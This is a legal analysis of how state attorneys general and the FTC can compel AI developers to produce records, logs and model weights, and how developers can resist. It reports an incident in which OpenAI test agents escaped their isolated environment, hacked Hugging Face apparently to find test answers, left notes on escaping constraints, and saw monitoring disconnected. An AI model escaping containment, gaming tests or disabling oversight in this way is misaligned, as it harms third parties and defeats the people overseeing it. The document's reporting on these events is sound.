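No court appears to have impounded a model under these statutes, so whether one could depends for now on their wording. In Illinois, New Jersey and Texas, impoundment applies only to an item that someone has "produced in accordance with" the Act, so the attorney general cannot use the clause to remove weights from a data centre. The company would first have to hand them over or lose a court fight over production, and impoundment would then let the state keep them. A developer that wanted to protect its weights would therefore focus on resisting production.

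The statutes list records alongside books, documents, accounts and papers. A court would readily treat stored conversations as records, since they preserve what users and the system wrote. Weights are harder to classify, and a developer could object, as it could to an FTC demand, that they are a working product and not a record. These lists also lack the phrase "or other document" that helps the FTC. The state could reply that weights also preserve text, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data word for word.

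Treating model weights as a sample of merchandise raises a different problem, because customers never receive the weights. The definition of merchandise in Justia's *2020 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2020) begins with "any objects, wares" and extends to intangibles and services, so it almost certainly covers a chatbot subscription. But subscribers buy replies, so taking the weights is like taking a bakery's oven, rather than a loaf, as a sample of what it sells. The attorney general's best argument is that a few saved replies would poorly represent a product that answers everyone differently, and that only the model preserves the product's behaviour.

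The merchandise argument is much easier to make for an open-weight model, because the developer distributes the file itself for others to download and run. The attorney general would also have little need to impound the file, because staff could download a copy.

In Illinois and New Jersey, the attorney general could argue that model weights are documents or that they are merchandise, and needs to win only one of these arguments to impound them. Texas allows impoundment only of samples of merchandise. If a Texas court rejected the merchandise argument, the state could still demand the weights as documentary material, but it could only inspect and copy them, not take custody. The state can go to court if "satisfactory copying or reproduction" is impossible and the company refuses to surrender the material, so a developer that refused to let any copy leave its building might have to defend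 that refusal before a judge.

### What custody of a copyable file would mean

Impounding an account book preserves it and prevents its owner from altering it, with the side effect that the owner can no longer use it. A copy of a model can preserve the evidence while the company keeps using the original. However, anyone who stole the copy could run the model, a danger that an account book does not pose. A judge asked to impound a model's weights would have to decide who holds the copy and who may use it.

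The least intrusive arrangement would be a hashed snapshot. The company would save a copy of the weights, system prompt, filters and settings, and give the attorney general a hash of the files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of them. If the company later produced the snapshot, anyone could use the hash to check that it had not changed. This costs little and keeps the weights inside the company, but the state depends on the company to save the right version and keep it safe. The hash also cannot show that users were talking to the saved version during the period under investigation, so investigators would need deployment records as well. Because the attorney general would hold only the hash, a court might regard this as preservation rather than impoundment.

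Escrow would come closer to the statutory language. A neutral custodian would hold an encrypted copy of the model on the state's behalf and release it only if the judge agreed. This would protect the evidence even if the company lost or destroyed its own copy. It would be hard to find a custodian with security as good as the developer's, because the developer may spend heavily to keep the same file from foreign governments. Investigators could also learn little from the copy unless the custodian had the software that runs the model and the investigators had suitable hardware.

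Under supervised access, the company would keep the frozen model on its own computers and run it for investigators, who would send it test questions while both sides recorded the session. The attorney general could base such a request on the power to examine merchandise, without an impoundment order. Patent litigants already use a similar arrangement for source code, which the other side's experts read on an isolated computer. The statutes do not specify whether a company must provide staff and computing time for these tests, which could be expensive in a large investigation.

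A judge could sensibly order a snapshot immediately to preserve the evidence and leave access to be negotiated later. Escrow would make more sense if the state had reason to doubt the company's honesty or its ability to keep the files.

Under any of these arrangements, the company could keep serving the model from its own copies, and could update it as long as it kept the frozen version. An order covering every copy would shut the model down, but an attorney general would struggle to justify it as impoundment, because the clause provides for holding evidence during proceedings and one faithful copy is enough for that. A state that wants a chatbot taken off the market has to seek an injunction, either by proving its case or, in Illinois, on the ground that the company has refused to answer.

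The impoundment clauses also leave unclear what should happen to a file when custody ends. They let the attorney general keep an item until the proceedings finish. An account book is then returned, but with model weights, the state should delete its copy and any copies its experts made. The statutes do not require this deletion, so the order would need to.

### A demand written for AI systems

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since 1 January 2026, lets the state attorney general demand information specifically about AI systems. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* requires the attorney general to set up an online complaint form. If a complaint alleges a violation, the attorney general can send the person it names a civil investigative demand (CID), using procedures from the state's antitrust law. Tech Policy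 Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that a single complaint is enough, without reasonable suspicion. The Act lists eight things the attorney general may request.

| What the attorney general may request | What this could bring out about a chatbot |
|---|---|
| A high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits | Whether the company intended it for companionship, homework or general use |
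| A description of the type of data used to program or train it | Broad categories, such as web text or user conversations, but not the data |
| A high-level description of the categories of input data | Whether it processes images, health details or memories of earlier chats |
| A high-level description of its outputs | Whether it produces text, images or actions, though probably not examples of harmful replies |
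| Any metrics used to evaluate its performance | Test scores, including safety scores if the company treats safety as part of performance |
| Any known limitations | Failures that the company had already recognised |
| A high-level description of monitoring and user safeguards after deployment, including a deployer's oversight process | Filters, age checks and the handling of conversations about self-harm |
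| Any other relevant documentation reasonably necessary to the investigation | Possibly incident reports, staff messages and logs |

A company could answer most of the list with a summary written without consulting its databases. The requests for metrics and known limitations are more demanding because they cover "any" of them and are not limited to a high-level description. In its 2025 orders to chatbot companies, the FTC asked about similar subjects in far more detail, down to the thresholds in each safety test.

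The final item determines how far the provision reaches. A company could argue that "other" documentation means material like the seven items before it, which would exclude bulk logs and private messages. The attorney general could respond that the provision covers what is "reasonably necessary" and that investigating a harmful conversation requires access to it. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, at least for logs of the incident in the complaint. It is weaker for weights, since "documentation" ordinarily means material that describes a system, not the system itself.

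The attorney general will often need that last item because most of TRAIGA's prohibitions depend on intent. The Act forbids developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, and under it a disparate impact alone is not enough to show intent to discriminate. A high-level description of a chatbot's purpose is unlikely to reveal a forbidden one. Evidence of intent is more likely to be in fine-tuning instructions and in messages between the people who wrote them.

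The Act also gives companies reasons to produce their test records willingly. A company is not liable for a violation it discovered through its own testing, including red-teaming. It is also protected if it found the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The attorney general must give the company written notice and 60 days to fix the problem before suing. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

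The attorney general can use this demand only against the person named in the complaint. If someone reports a company that built a tutoring app on another firm's model, the provision does not cover the model's developer unless a complaint names it too. The chapter leaves in place the older powers under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which allow demands to anyone who may hold relevant documents. For a chatbot that misled its users, a Texas investigator would probably do better with the older law, which requires neither a complaint nor a 60-day wait. TRAIGA adds most to these powers when the concern is a prohibited purpose. Unlike the state laws that require frontier developers to report regularly, it obliges a company to describe its system only when someone complains.

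### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI before the multistate subpoena arrived. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the lawsuit and a separate criminal investigation. State prosecutors opened that investigation in April or May 2026, after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the accused gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. In a criminal case, prosecutors can also seek search warrants, but the announcement does not explain how they obtained these logs. OpenAI has said that it cooperated with law enforcement over the Florida State shooting and a second one, and that its models repeatedly encouraged the individuals to seek real-world support, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible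 user harm*.

The civil suit followed on 1 June. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and of creating a public nuisance. It also seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Florida relies only on state law and expressly disclaims any federal claim, which should help it keep the case in Florida state court.

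Florida does not appear to have relied on compelled records for this complaint. The state alleges OpenAI's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for allegations they expect to prove later. Its account of OpenAI's marketing draws on advertisements, LinkedIn posts and blog entries. Its account of the company's private deliberations cites news reports of diary entries that OpenAI's president had to read aloud in a trial brought by Elon Musk. The claim that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings will be harder to prove with public material, so the state will probably need discovery.

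### The multistate subpoena of June 2026

On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of states. Besides the subjects already mentioned, such as sycophancy and health data, it covers user engagement and retention, minors, older users and company policies, according to the Wall Street Journal's list as quoted by Goddard. If OpenAI's records showed that sycophantic replies kept users engaged, and that staff knew this when they chose what to train for, the states could argue that the company had profited from a trait it should have corrected.

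The FTC asked OpenAI about false statements in 2023 and asked seven companies about harmful chatbot replies in 2025. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) therefore overstates the novelty of the states' investigation by calling it the first major one into how a chatbot behaves and not just how it uses data. The investigation is more unusual in naming sycophancy as a separate subject.

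The coalition may include 42 states, but not all reports give that number. Harvey and Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, both give the number as 42. Condon, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote only of "several states" and received no reply from a dozen attorneys general. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) gives no number. Harvey equates the coalition with the 42 attorneys general who wrote to chatbot companies in December 2025, so the figure may come from that letter.

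A coalition has no subpoena power. One state issues the demand under its own law, presumably section 63(12) in this case, and the others depend on that state being willing and legally able to share the results. California law lists divulging evidence among the state's investigative powers, while Texas normally needs the company's consent or a court order to show documents to anyone outside the attorney general's office. Companies often agree to sharing anyway, because one large production is cheaper than dozens of smaller ones.

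OpenAI had confidentially filed for a stock market listing days earlier, and Stan put its valuation at $852 billion. Harvey notes that a company must disclose an investigation of this size to investors. This gives the states leverage that does not depend on any court, because OpenAI would want to report progress in the investigation when it sells shares. The company said it would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general.

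### Which investigations led to lawsuits

In October 2026, four months after the subpoena, eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI. The allegations include dangerous medical advice and harmful conversations with vulnerable users (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The suits rest on state consumer protection laws, according to Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*. Arizona presents its case as one about false assurances of safety (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). The states also object to OpenAI's "cyberhacking agents", according to the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The published list of what the June subpoena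 covers does not include that subject.

The June subpoena probably contributed to these suits, but this has not been established. The coalition's membership is not public, and four months is a short time to negotiate, receive and review a large production of records. The states may have relied mainly on public material, as Florida did.

California, like Alabama, subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. It sued the company about six weeks later, by mid-November, which is the shortest known gap between a demand and a lawsuit. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk. Because the gap was so short, California may have sued before it received everything it had asked for.

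California opened an inquiry into xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, on 14 January 2026 over sexually explicit material that people had produced with Grok without the subjects' consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Nine days later, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand stronger action. Such a letter does not compel an answer, and the article, written by lawyers at O'Melveny, mentions no subpoena to xAI. It describes Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies, filed earlier in 2026, as the first state lawsuit over an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the company misled parents and minors about the safety of its chatbots, and seeks an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits.

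## What did investigators ask for after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the agents escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. According to California's later lawsuit, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 agents. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had detected the attack, and it announced the incident on 21 July. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

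### The letter from fifteen states

On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general, including those of Iowa, Alabama, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the intrusion. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, signed the letter first, and her office published it (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The attorneys general had no company records yet, so they based their account on news reports and Hugging Face's interim technical report. They focused particularly on signs that OpenAI might have foreseen the danger. Reuters had reported that an agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. It also reported that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several tests running at once. If accurate, these reports would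 help the states argue that OpenAI knew its safeguards were weak.

In the letter, the states mainly demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. They listed eleven categories of material to keep, including anything on the intrusion, the unreleased model involved, OpenAI's internal reviews, earlier intrusions, and staff recommendations for more safeguards. They did not ask OpenAI to hand anything over and set no deadline, but they warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. If OpenAI deleted test records after 3 August, it could hardly claim that it had not expected a legal dispute.

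The category for the unreleased model covered "all materials relating in any way" to it. In a preservation demand, that wording reasonably includes the weights. OpenAI only has to store a copy, which could matter later if the company kept training the model.

The states also asked OpenAI to stop internal evaluations that prompt its models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths" until it showed that it could run them safely. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) later described this as a demand to cease all tests that led to the hacking, which sounds broader than the letter. Only an injunction could have forced OpenAI to stop.

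Finally, the states demanded that OpenAI protect its staff from retaliation for "any protected whistleblowing activity" or for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct by the company.

### Alabama's sixteen requests

The Alabama Attorney General's Office issued a subpoena on 20 August and announced it four days later. It sent the subpoena by certified mail to OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco, with a deadline of 10 a.m. on 14 September. The full text is public under the title *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation*.

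Alabama cited only section 8-19-9 of the state code as legal authority for the subpoena. Attorney General Steve Marshall said his office wanted to find out whether OpenAI had violated the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The press release called the incident a "data breach", but the subpoena does not rely on a data breach statute.

| What Alabama wanted | Requests | Main contents |
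|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | Every employee, officer and agent involved in the intrusion or the testing that led to it |
| Incident records | 2–6, 10 | All documents on the intrusion and the testing; the systems and credentials involved; how OpenAI found out; the safety measures in place; harm to anyone |
| The unreleased model | 7 | All materials relating to it |
| Safety concerns and policies | 8, 9, 14 | Every staff member who raised a concern about model testing, with the related documents; policies for safe evaluation, and concerns about a lack of them |
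| Other incidents and risky tests | 11–13, 15, 16 | Other intrusions and uses of credentials; the notes for future versions; tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks |

Several requests call for written answers as well as documents. For instance, OpenAI had to describe its safety measures "in detail" and list every network, account and device involved. When Alabama asked for documents, it nearly always asked for all of them. The exception is request 10, on the harm the intrusion caused, which requires only documents "sufficient to ascertain" the answer. The FTC often used this limit in its 2025 orders to chatbot companies.

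The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that six of the requests repeat the August letter almost word for word. Some of that language came from OpenAI's blog post on the incident, so the company cannot easily object that the wording is unclear. The request about the notes is based on the Reuters report. If no such notes existed, OpenAI would have to say so, because Alabama instructed it to state when it had nothing to produce.

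Alabama also defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" by two web pages, OpenAI's blog post and Hugging Face's technical report, as they stood on particular dates in August, so later edits could not change what the subpoena covered. The definition extended to any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents that month, whether or not Hugging Face was the victim.

### Does request 7 cover the weights?

Alabama defined "document" partly by citing Rule 1001 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which treats letters, words or numbers set down in any form as a "writing". The state added "any record or other tangible media of expression", however created or stored. Each version that differs in any way counts as a separate document. The definition does not require a human author, so it covers an agent's notes and commands as well as staff emails.

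In Request 7, Alabama asked for "all materials" relating to what OpenAI's blog post called the "pre-release AI model". Read literally, this covers the model's weights, which are numbers in a file and so fit the definition of a document. Alabama did not define "materials", but the term is presumably at least as broad. Alabama also told OpenAI to supply every earlier version of each document it handed over. Read just as literally, that would have required OpenAI to send every copy of the model it saved during training.

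OpenAI could reasonably answer that material "relating" to a model means material about it, such as test results, design notes and release plans. The request's history supports this reading. Alabama took the wording from a preservation letter, where broad language puts little burden on the recipient, and may not have considered what handing over everything the request described would involve.

A court would probably hesitate to order OpenAI to produce the weights on this wording, because Alabama neither named them nor arranged to keep them secure. The states wrote in their letter that the model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model used in the test, and that the company had run the test without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity. Someone who stole such a model from a state office could do real damage with it. Alabama would also learn more about the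 intrusion from logs of the test than from the weights.

### Hard drives, page images and an oath

Alabama's production instructions suit ordinary office records. OpenAI was to convert most documents into letter-size page images, number each page and add searchable text. It was to keep spreadsheets and databases in their original format and supply any keys and instructions needed to read proprietary software. It was to deliver everything on a CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive that a Windows PC could read. The accompanying data fields include the reminder time on a meeting invitation.

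There is no specification for model files, but two clauses could apply to them. One required OpenAI to consult the state before producing audio, video or "less common but similar data types". The other required it to report any document it could not convert to a page image, after which Alabama could ask for the original. Under either clause, OpenAI and the state would have to discuss the model weights before OpenAI sent them.

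The instructions could cause trouble even for the incident records. If OpenAI kept its agents' logs as text files, the default format would turn them into thousands of page images, which investigators could not sort or count as they could a database. Alabama also required OpenAI to confirm that its files were free of computer viruses, but records of a cyberattack may well contain attack code that a virus scanner could flag. An engineer from each side could settle both problems in one conversation, but they show that the format of a demand needs as much thought as its subject.

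The person who supervised OpenAI's response to the subpoena must swear in a notarized affidavit that the search was "diligent, complete, and comprehensive", that the company withheld nothing except privileged material, and that nobody concealed or altered anything. The affidavit must come with a list of everyone who prepared the response and everyone who could testify that it is complete. If a relevant document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. That requirement may be the most revealing part of the subpoena, because OpenAI routinely deletes test data.

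The affidavit is probably a standard form. Its notary line still has "2025" printed in it, and its sentence on concealment names only OpenAI OpCo, although Alabama defined "OpenAI" to include six named entities and all their affiliates.

### How broad was the subpoena?

Many of the requests have no start date. Alabama asked about other intrusions by any OpenAI model at any time, and about every safety concern that anyone had ever raised over "any model testing". Older records could help show whether OpenAI had been warned, but concerns about tests of much weaker models years earlier would reveal little about the risks it took in July 2026. Alabama could have limited these requests to the previous two years and lost very little relevant evidence.

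The Next Web pointed out a more serious weakness. Alabama brought a consumer protection investigation, but none of its sixteen requests mentions Alabama consumers or conduct directed at the state. Even the request about harm covers loss to "any person", anywhere. This would be the obvious ground for OpenAI to contest the subpoena's scope.

Alabama could answer that OpenAI offers the same products and makes the same safety promises there as elsewhere, so records of its safety failures help show whether those promises were true. This theory is plausible, but the requests do little to support it. Alabama did not directly request advertising, statements to customers or the number of users in the state. Investigators can collect public statements themselves, but only OpenAI knows how many Alabamians pay for its products. A request for that number would have tied the other sixteen requests much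 more closely to the statute.

### Naming the staff who raised concerns

Request 8 requires OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern or complaint about the safety or security of model testing. Under Alabama's definitions, OpenAI must give each person's name, home or business address, telephone number and email. Request 9 covers the documents about each concern.

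Investigators have good reason to want these names, because people who objected to a test know what the company was told and who overruled them, and a lawyer's summary may leave that out. With their contact details, the state can speak to them without relying on the company to choose its witnesses. The Next Web concludes that the request and the August letter's demand for whistleblower protection work together.

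The protection against retaliation is much weaker than the request for names. The letter could not bind OpenAI, and Alabama did not repeat in the subpoena its demand that the company not retaliate. The letter's wording may also not cover some of the people on the list, since an employee who complained to a manager that a test was badly designed may not have engaged in "protected whistleblowing activity" or reported unlawful or harmful conduct. To answer, the company would have to compile a list of its internal critics, some of whom may have spoken up expecting the matter to stay inside the company. Alabama also did not promise to keep their names confidential.

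Raising concerns is also part of an AI safety worker's job. A literal answer might name most of a safety team, making it hard to find the few people who had serious warnings about the July test. Alabama could have asked for the documents first, with names removed, and then requested the identities of the people whose warnings mattered. It could also have required OpenAI to tell staff how to contact the attorney general's office directly.

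### OpenAI's first replies

According to The Next Web, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said in August that the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers, and that it would give the relevant authorities a technical report and publish its findings. OpenAI released a report on 26 August, two days after Alabama's announcement, acknowledging that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The company also said in the report that it was building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

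The report probably answered some of Alabama's questions, but OpenAI chose what to include, and publishing a report is different from producing the underlying records under oath. It is unclear what else OpenAI sent to Alabama by 14 September. Iowa and Montana, which also signed the August letter, were among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, in cases that also concern its "cyberhacking agents".

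### California's subpoena and what came back

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. His office had a relationship with OpenAI that the other states lacked, having cleared the company's corporate restructuring a year earlier. The binding agreement behind that clearance included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a POLITICO report, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

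California served its subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The investigation covers incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, so it extends beyond Hugging Face. Duball reported that Bonta wanted more detail about the models' security and risks. Less is publicly known about California's individual requests than about Alabama's.

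The best evidence of how OpenAI responded comes from California, which sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "subpoenas" in the plural, so there was apparently at least one more than the office had announced on 1 October. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

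OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He also accused the state of singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The longer statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that OpenAI had notified affected organisations, but does not address what the company produced in response to the subpoenas. Outsiders cannot judge that dispute without seeing the requests and the answers.

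According to California, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports from the complaint. Part of the gap may exist because a company can set a higher threshold for announcing an incident than for recording one internally. Even so, the larger figure supports the state's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. California obtained that figure through an investigation it considers obstructed.

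California sued over the underlying conduct instead of asking a court to enforce the subpoenas. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had threatened to do the same to companies that stall. The state can now seek the missing records through discovery. It alleges violations of its Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. It wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, restitution, the profits from any violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state has much more to gain from the order, or from counting a violation for each person who heard the company's safety claims.

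### The FTC's investigation

On 30 September, the day California served its subpoena, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official described the investigation as industry-wide, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News noted that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had reported incidents in which its agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

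*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC began its investigation before the Hugging Face intrusion. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a New York Post report that it had been under way for months. News of the investigation came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI, but this is true at most of federal regulators, since Alabama had issued its subpoena almost six weeks earlier.

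The investigation also involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, but reports differ on how. Capelouto and Gold list METR among the organisations under investigation. CBS News reported only that the FTC planned to request information from it, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post summarising the coverage. The CBS account fits more easily with consumer protection law, because METR does not sell chatbots to the public.

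An evaluator's files could be very useful to the FTC because they may include an outsider's account of what a developer learned about its model before release. But if evaluators expect to hand over their correspondence, developers may give them less access, and both may put less in writing. Most evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, so the FTC would do well to ask METR for specific test results and not for its informal exchanges.

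On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios broke the news in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), and an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the details, which come from a single unnamed Axios source. Each demand is more than 50 pages long, compared with 20 for the one OpenAI received in 2023. The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

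Alabama did not ask for the marketing materials. The FTC can use them to check each company's safety claims against its incident records. This comparison keeps the investigation within the FTC's consumer protection authority, even though the agents' best-known victim was another business.

Axios's source said that the FTC also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations and to compel leading executives to testify. Soon afterwards, on 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that same day, ahead of its stock market listing.

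Neither company's answers to the FTC are public as of early December 2026. Any petition to quash the October demands would have been due in early November and would be on the public record.

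## On what grounds can a company resist?

If California's account is right, OpenAI gave an attorney general very little, although no judge had ruled that it could withhold the rest. A company can delay this way for a while, but it can refuse for good only if a court accepts its objection. The general test for enforcing a subpoena favours the agency, so companies usually do better with a specific objection to part of the demand.

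### The general test

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). A federal wage regulator had subpoenaed newspaper publishers to find out whether they were breaking wage and hour law. The publishers argued that the First Amendment exempted them, and that a court should decide whether the law covered them before enforcing the subpoenas. The Court rejected both arguments. Under its test, the agency's investigation must have a purpose that Congress can authorise, and the documents it demands must be relevant to that purpose and not excessive for the inquiry.

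Under the ruling on coverage, an AI developer would normally have to produce records of a test it ran in its own laboratory, even if it believed consumer protection law did not apply to the test. It could argue about coverage later, if the agency sued.

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court gave agencies still more room. About four years after salt producers had last reported that they were complying with a court decree, the FTC ordered them to report in detail on their prices. The FTC had no evidence of a new violation, and two producers refused. The Court upheld the order, even assuming that the FTC was on a "fishing expedition." It compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion or because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. It also held that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

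State courts enforce state subpoenas under their own law, generally with a similar test.

### A demand for the weights, or for every log

Suppose the FTC, investigating whether a developer had exaggerated its chatbot's safety, demanded the model's full weights. The FTC has authority over deceptive claims, and a request for one named version of a model is definite. The weights are also relevant, at least loosely, because investigators could run the model and see whether it behaves as advertised. The developer's stronger argument would be that the demand is excessive, since staff could learn the same things from test results or by querying the model on the developer's own computers. The two Supreme Court cases require the demand to be reasonable, though not the least intrusive one possible, and a judge could weigh the risk that the weights would be stolen in deciding what is reasonable.

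In Morton Salt, a producer warned that if the FTC won, it might next make car companies file automobiles with their reports. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the limits on what counts as a report would stop the agency well short of that. A developer could cite this remark against a 6(b) order for its model weights. It would help much less against a civil investigative demand (CID), because Section 20 of the FTC Act covers documents and tangible things as well as reports.

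A company would have a stronger relevance objection to a demand for all of a chatbot's logs. An agency investigating conversations about self-harm has no obvious need for millions of people's conversations about recipes and homework. The agency could reply that it cannot rely on the company's filters to find the harmful conversations, because it wants to know whether those filters work. That justifies asking for a random sample in addition to the flagged conversations, but not for the whole archive. OpenAI had to produce a sample of this kind, with identifying details removed, in The New York Times' copyright suit.

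### Burden

A company can object that a broad demand takes engineers and lawyers away from other work, and that this burden is out of proportion to what the agency might learn. Agencies usually reply that the company has not shown how large the burden is, and courts tend to agree. The salt producers complained in their briefs about having to ship extensive files and expensive books, but they had never raised this with the FTC. The U.S. Supreme Court expected them to ask the agency for reasonable terms first and to offer evidence of the expense. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington added that some burden is inevitable, and that a company must show that compliance threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations.

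A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars is unlikely to meet that standard by adding up the hours its engineers would spend complying. It might get further by identifying a specific technical problem and its price, for example that searching its logs by topic would require running a classifier over every stored conversation. Even then, a judge would probably narrow the request rather than cancel it. A start-up with ten employees could make a much stronger case on the same facts.

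The salt producers also feared that the government might let daily penalties pile up while avoiding court review of the order. This could still happen with a 6(b) order. The Court declined to decide what remedy a company would have, but it was not prepared to say that judges would be powerless.

### Trade secrets

Developers guard their weights, training methods and data sources, and a competitor could profit from any of them. But federal law gives trade secrets no absolute privilege, as the Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979). When companies object to disclosing trade secrets, agencies reply that they already have a duty to keep the material confidential, and courts usually settle the dispute by restricting who may see it. The FTC's statute limits disclosure even without such restrictions. Some state laws protect companies less, so a company answering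 a state subpoena may want a written agreement before producing records, particularly if the state plans to share them with a coalition.

Confidentiality terms are better at protecting a document from rivals than at protecting model weights, because the main danger with weights is theft from the agency's servers, which a promise of secrecy does not prevent. A developer should therefore object to the place and method of inspection and offer access on its own premises. A judge can also accept this objection more easily than a flat refusal, because it leaves the agency a way to get the facts.

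### Safety tests run through lawyers

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. Some companies try to extend it to safety testing by having a law firm commission the tests. If the results are bad, the company can argue that they are part of its lawyers' advice and that enforcers may not see them.

Enforcers can answer a claim of attorney-client privilege with *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn's lawyers had sent questionnaires to its managers about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the replies with a summons, a form of investigative subpoena. The Supreme Court held that the replies were privileged, but that the privilege covers communications and not the facts in them. By the same logic, a developer could withhold its lawyer's memo on what a test means for its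 liability, but could not refuse to say under oath how often the model gave instructions for self-harm during the test.

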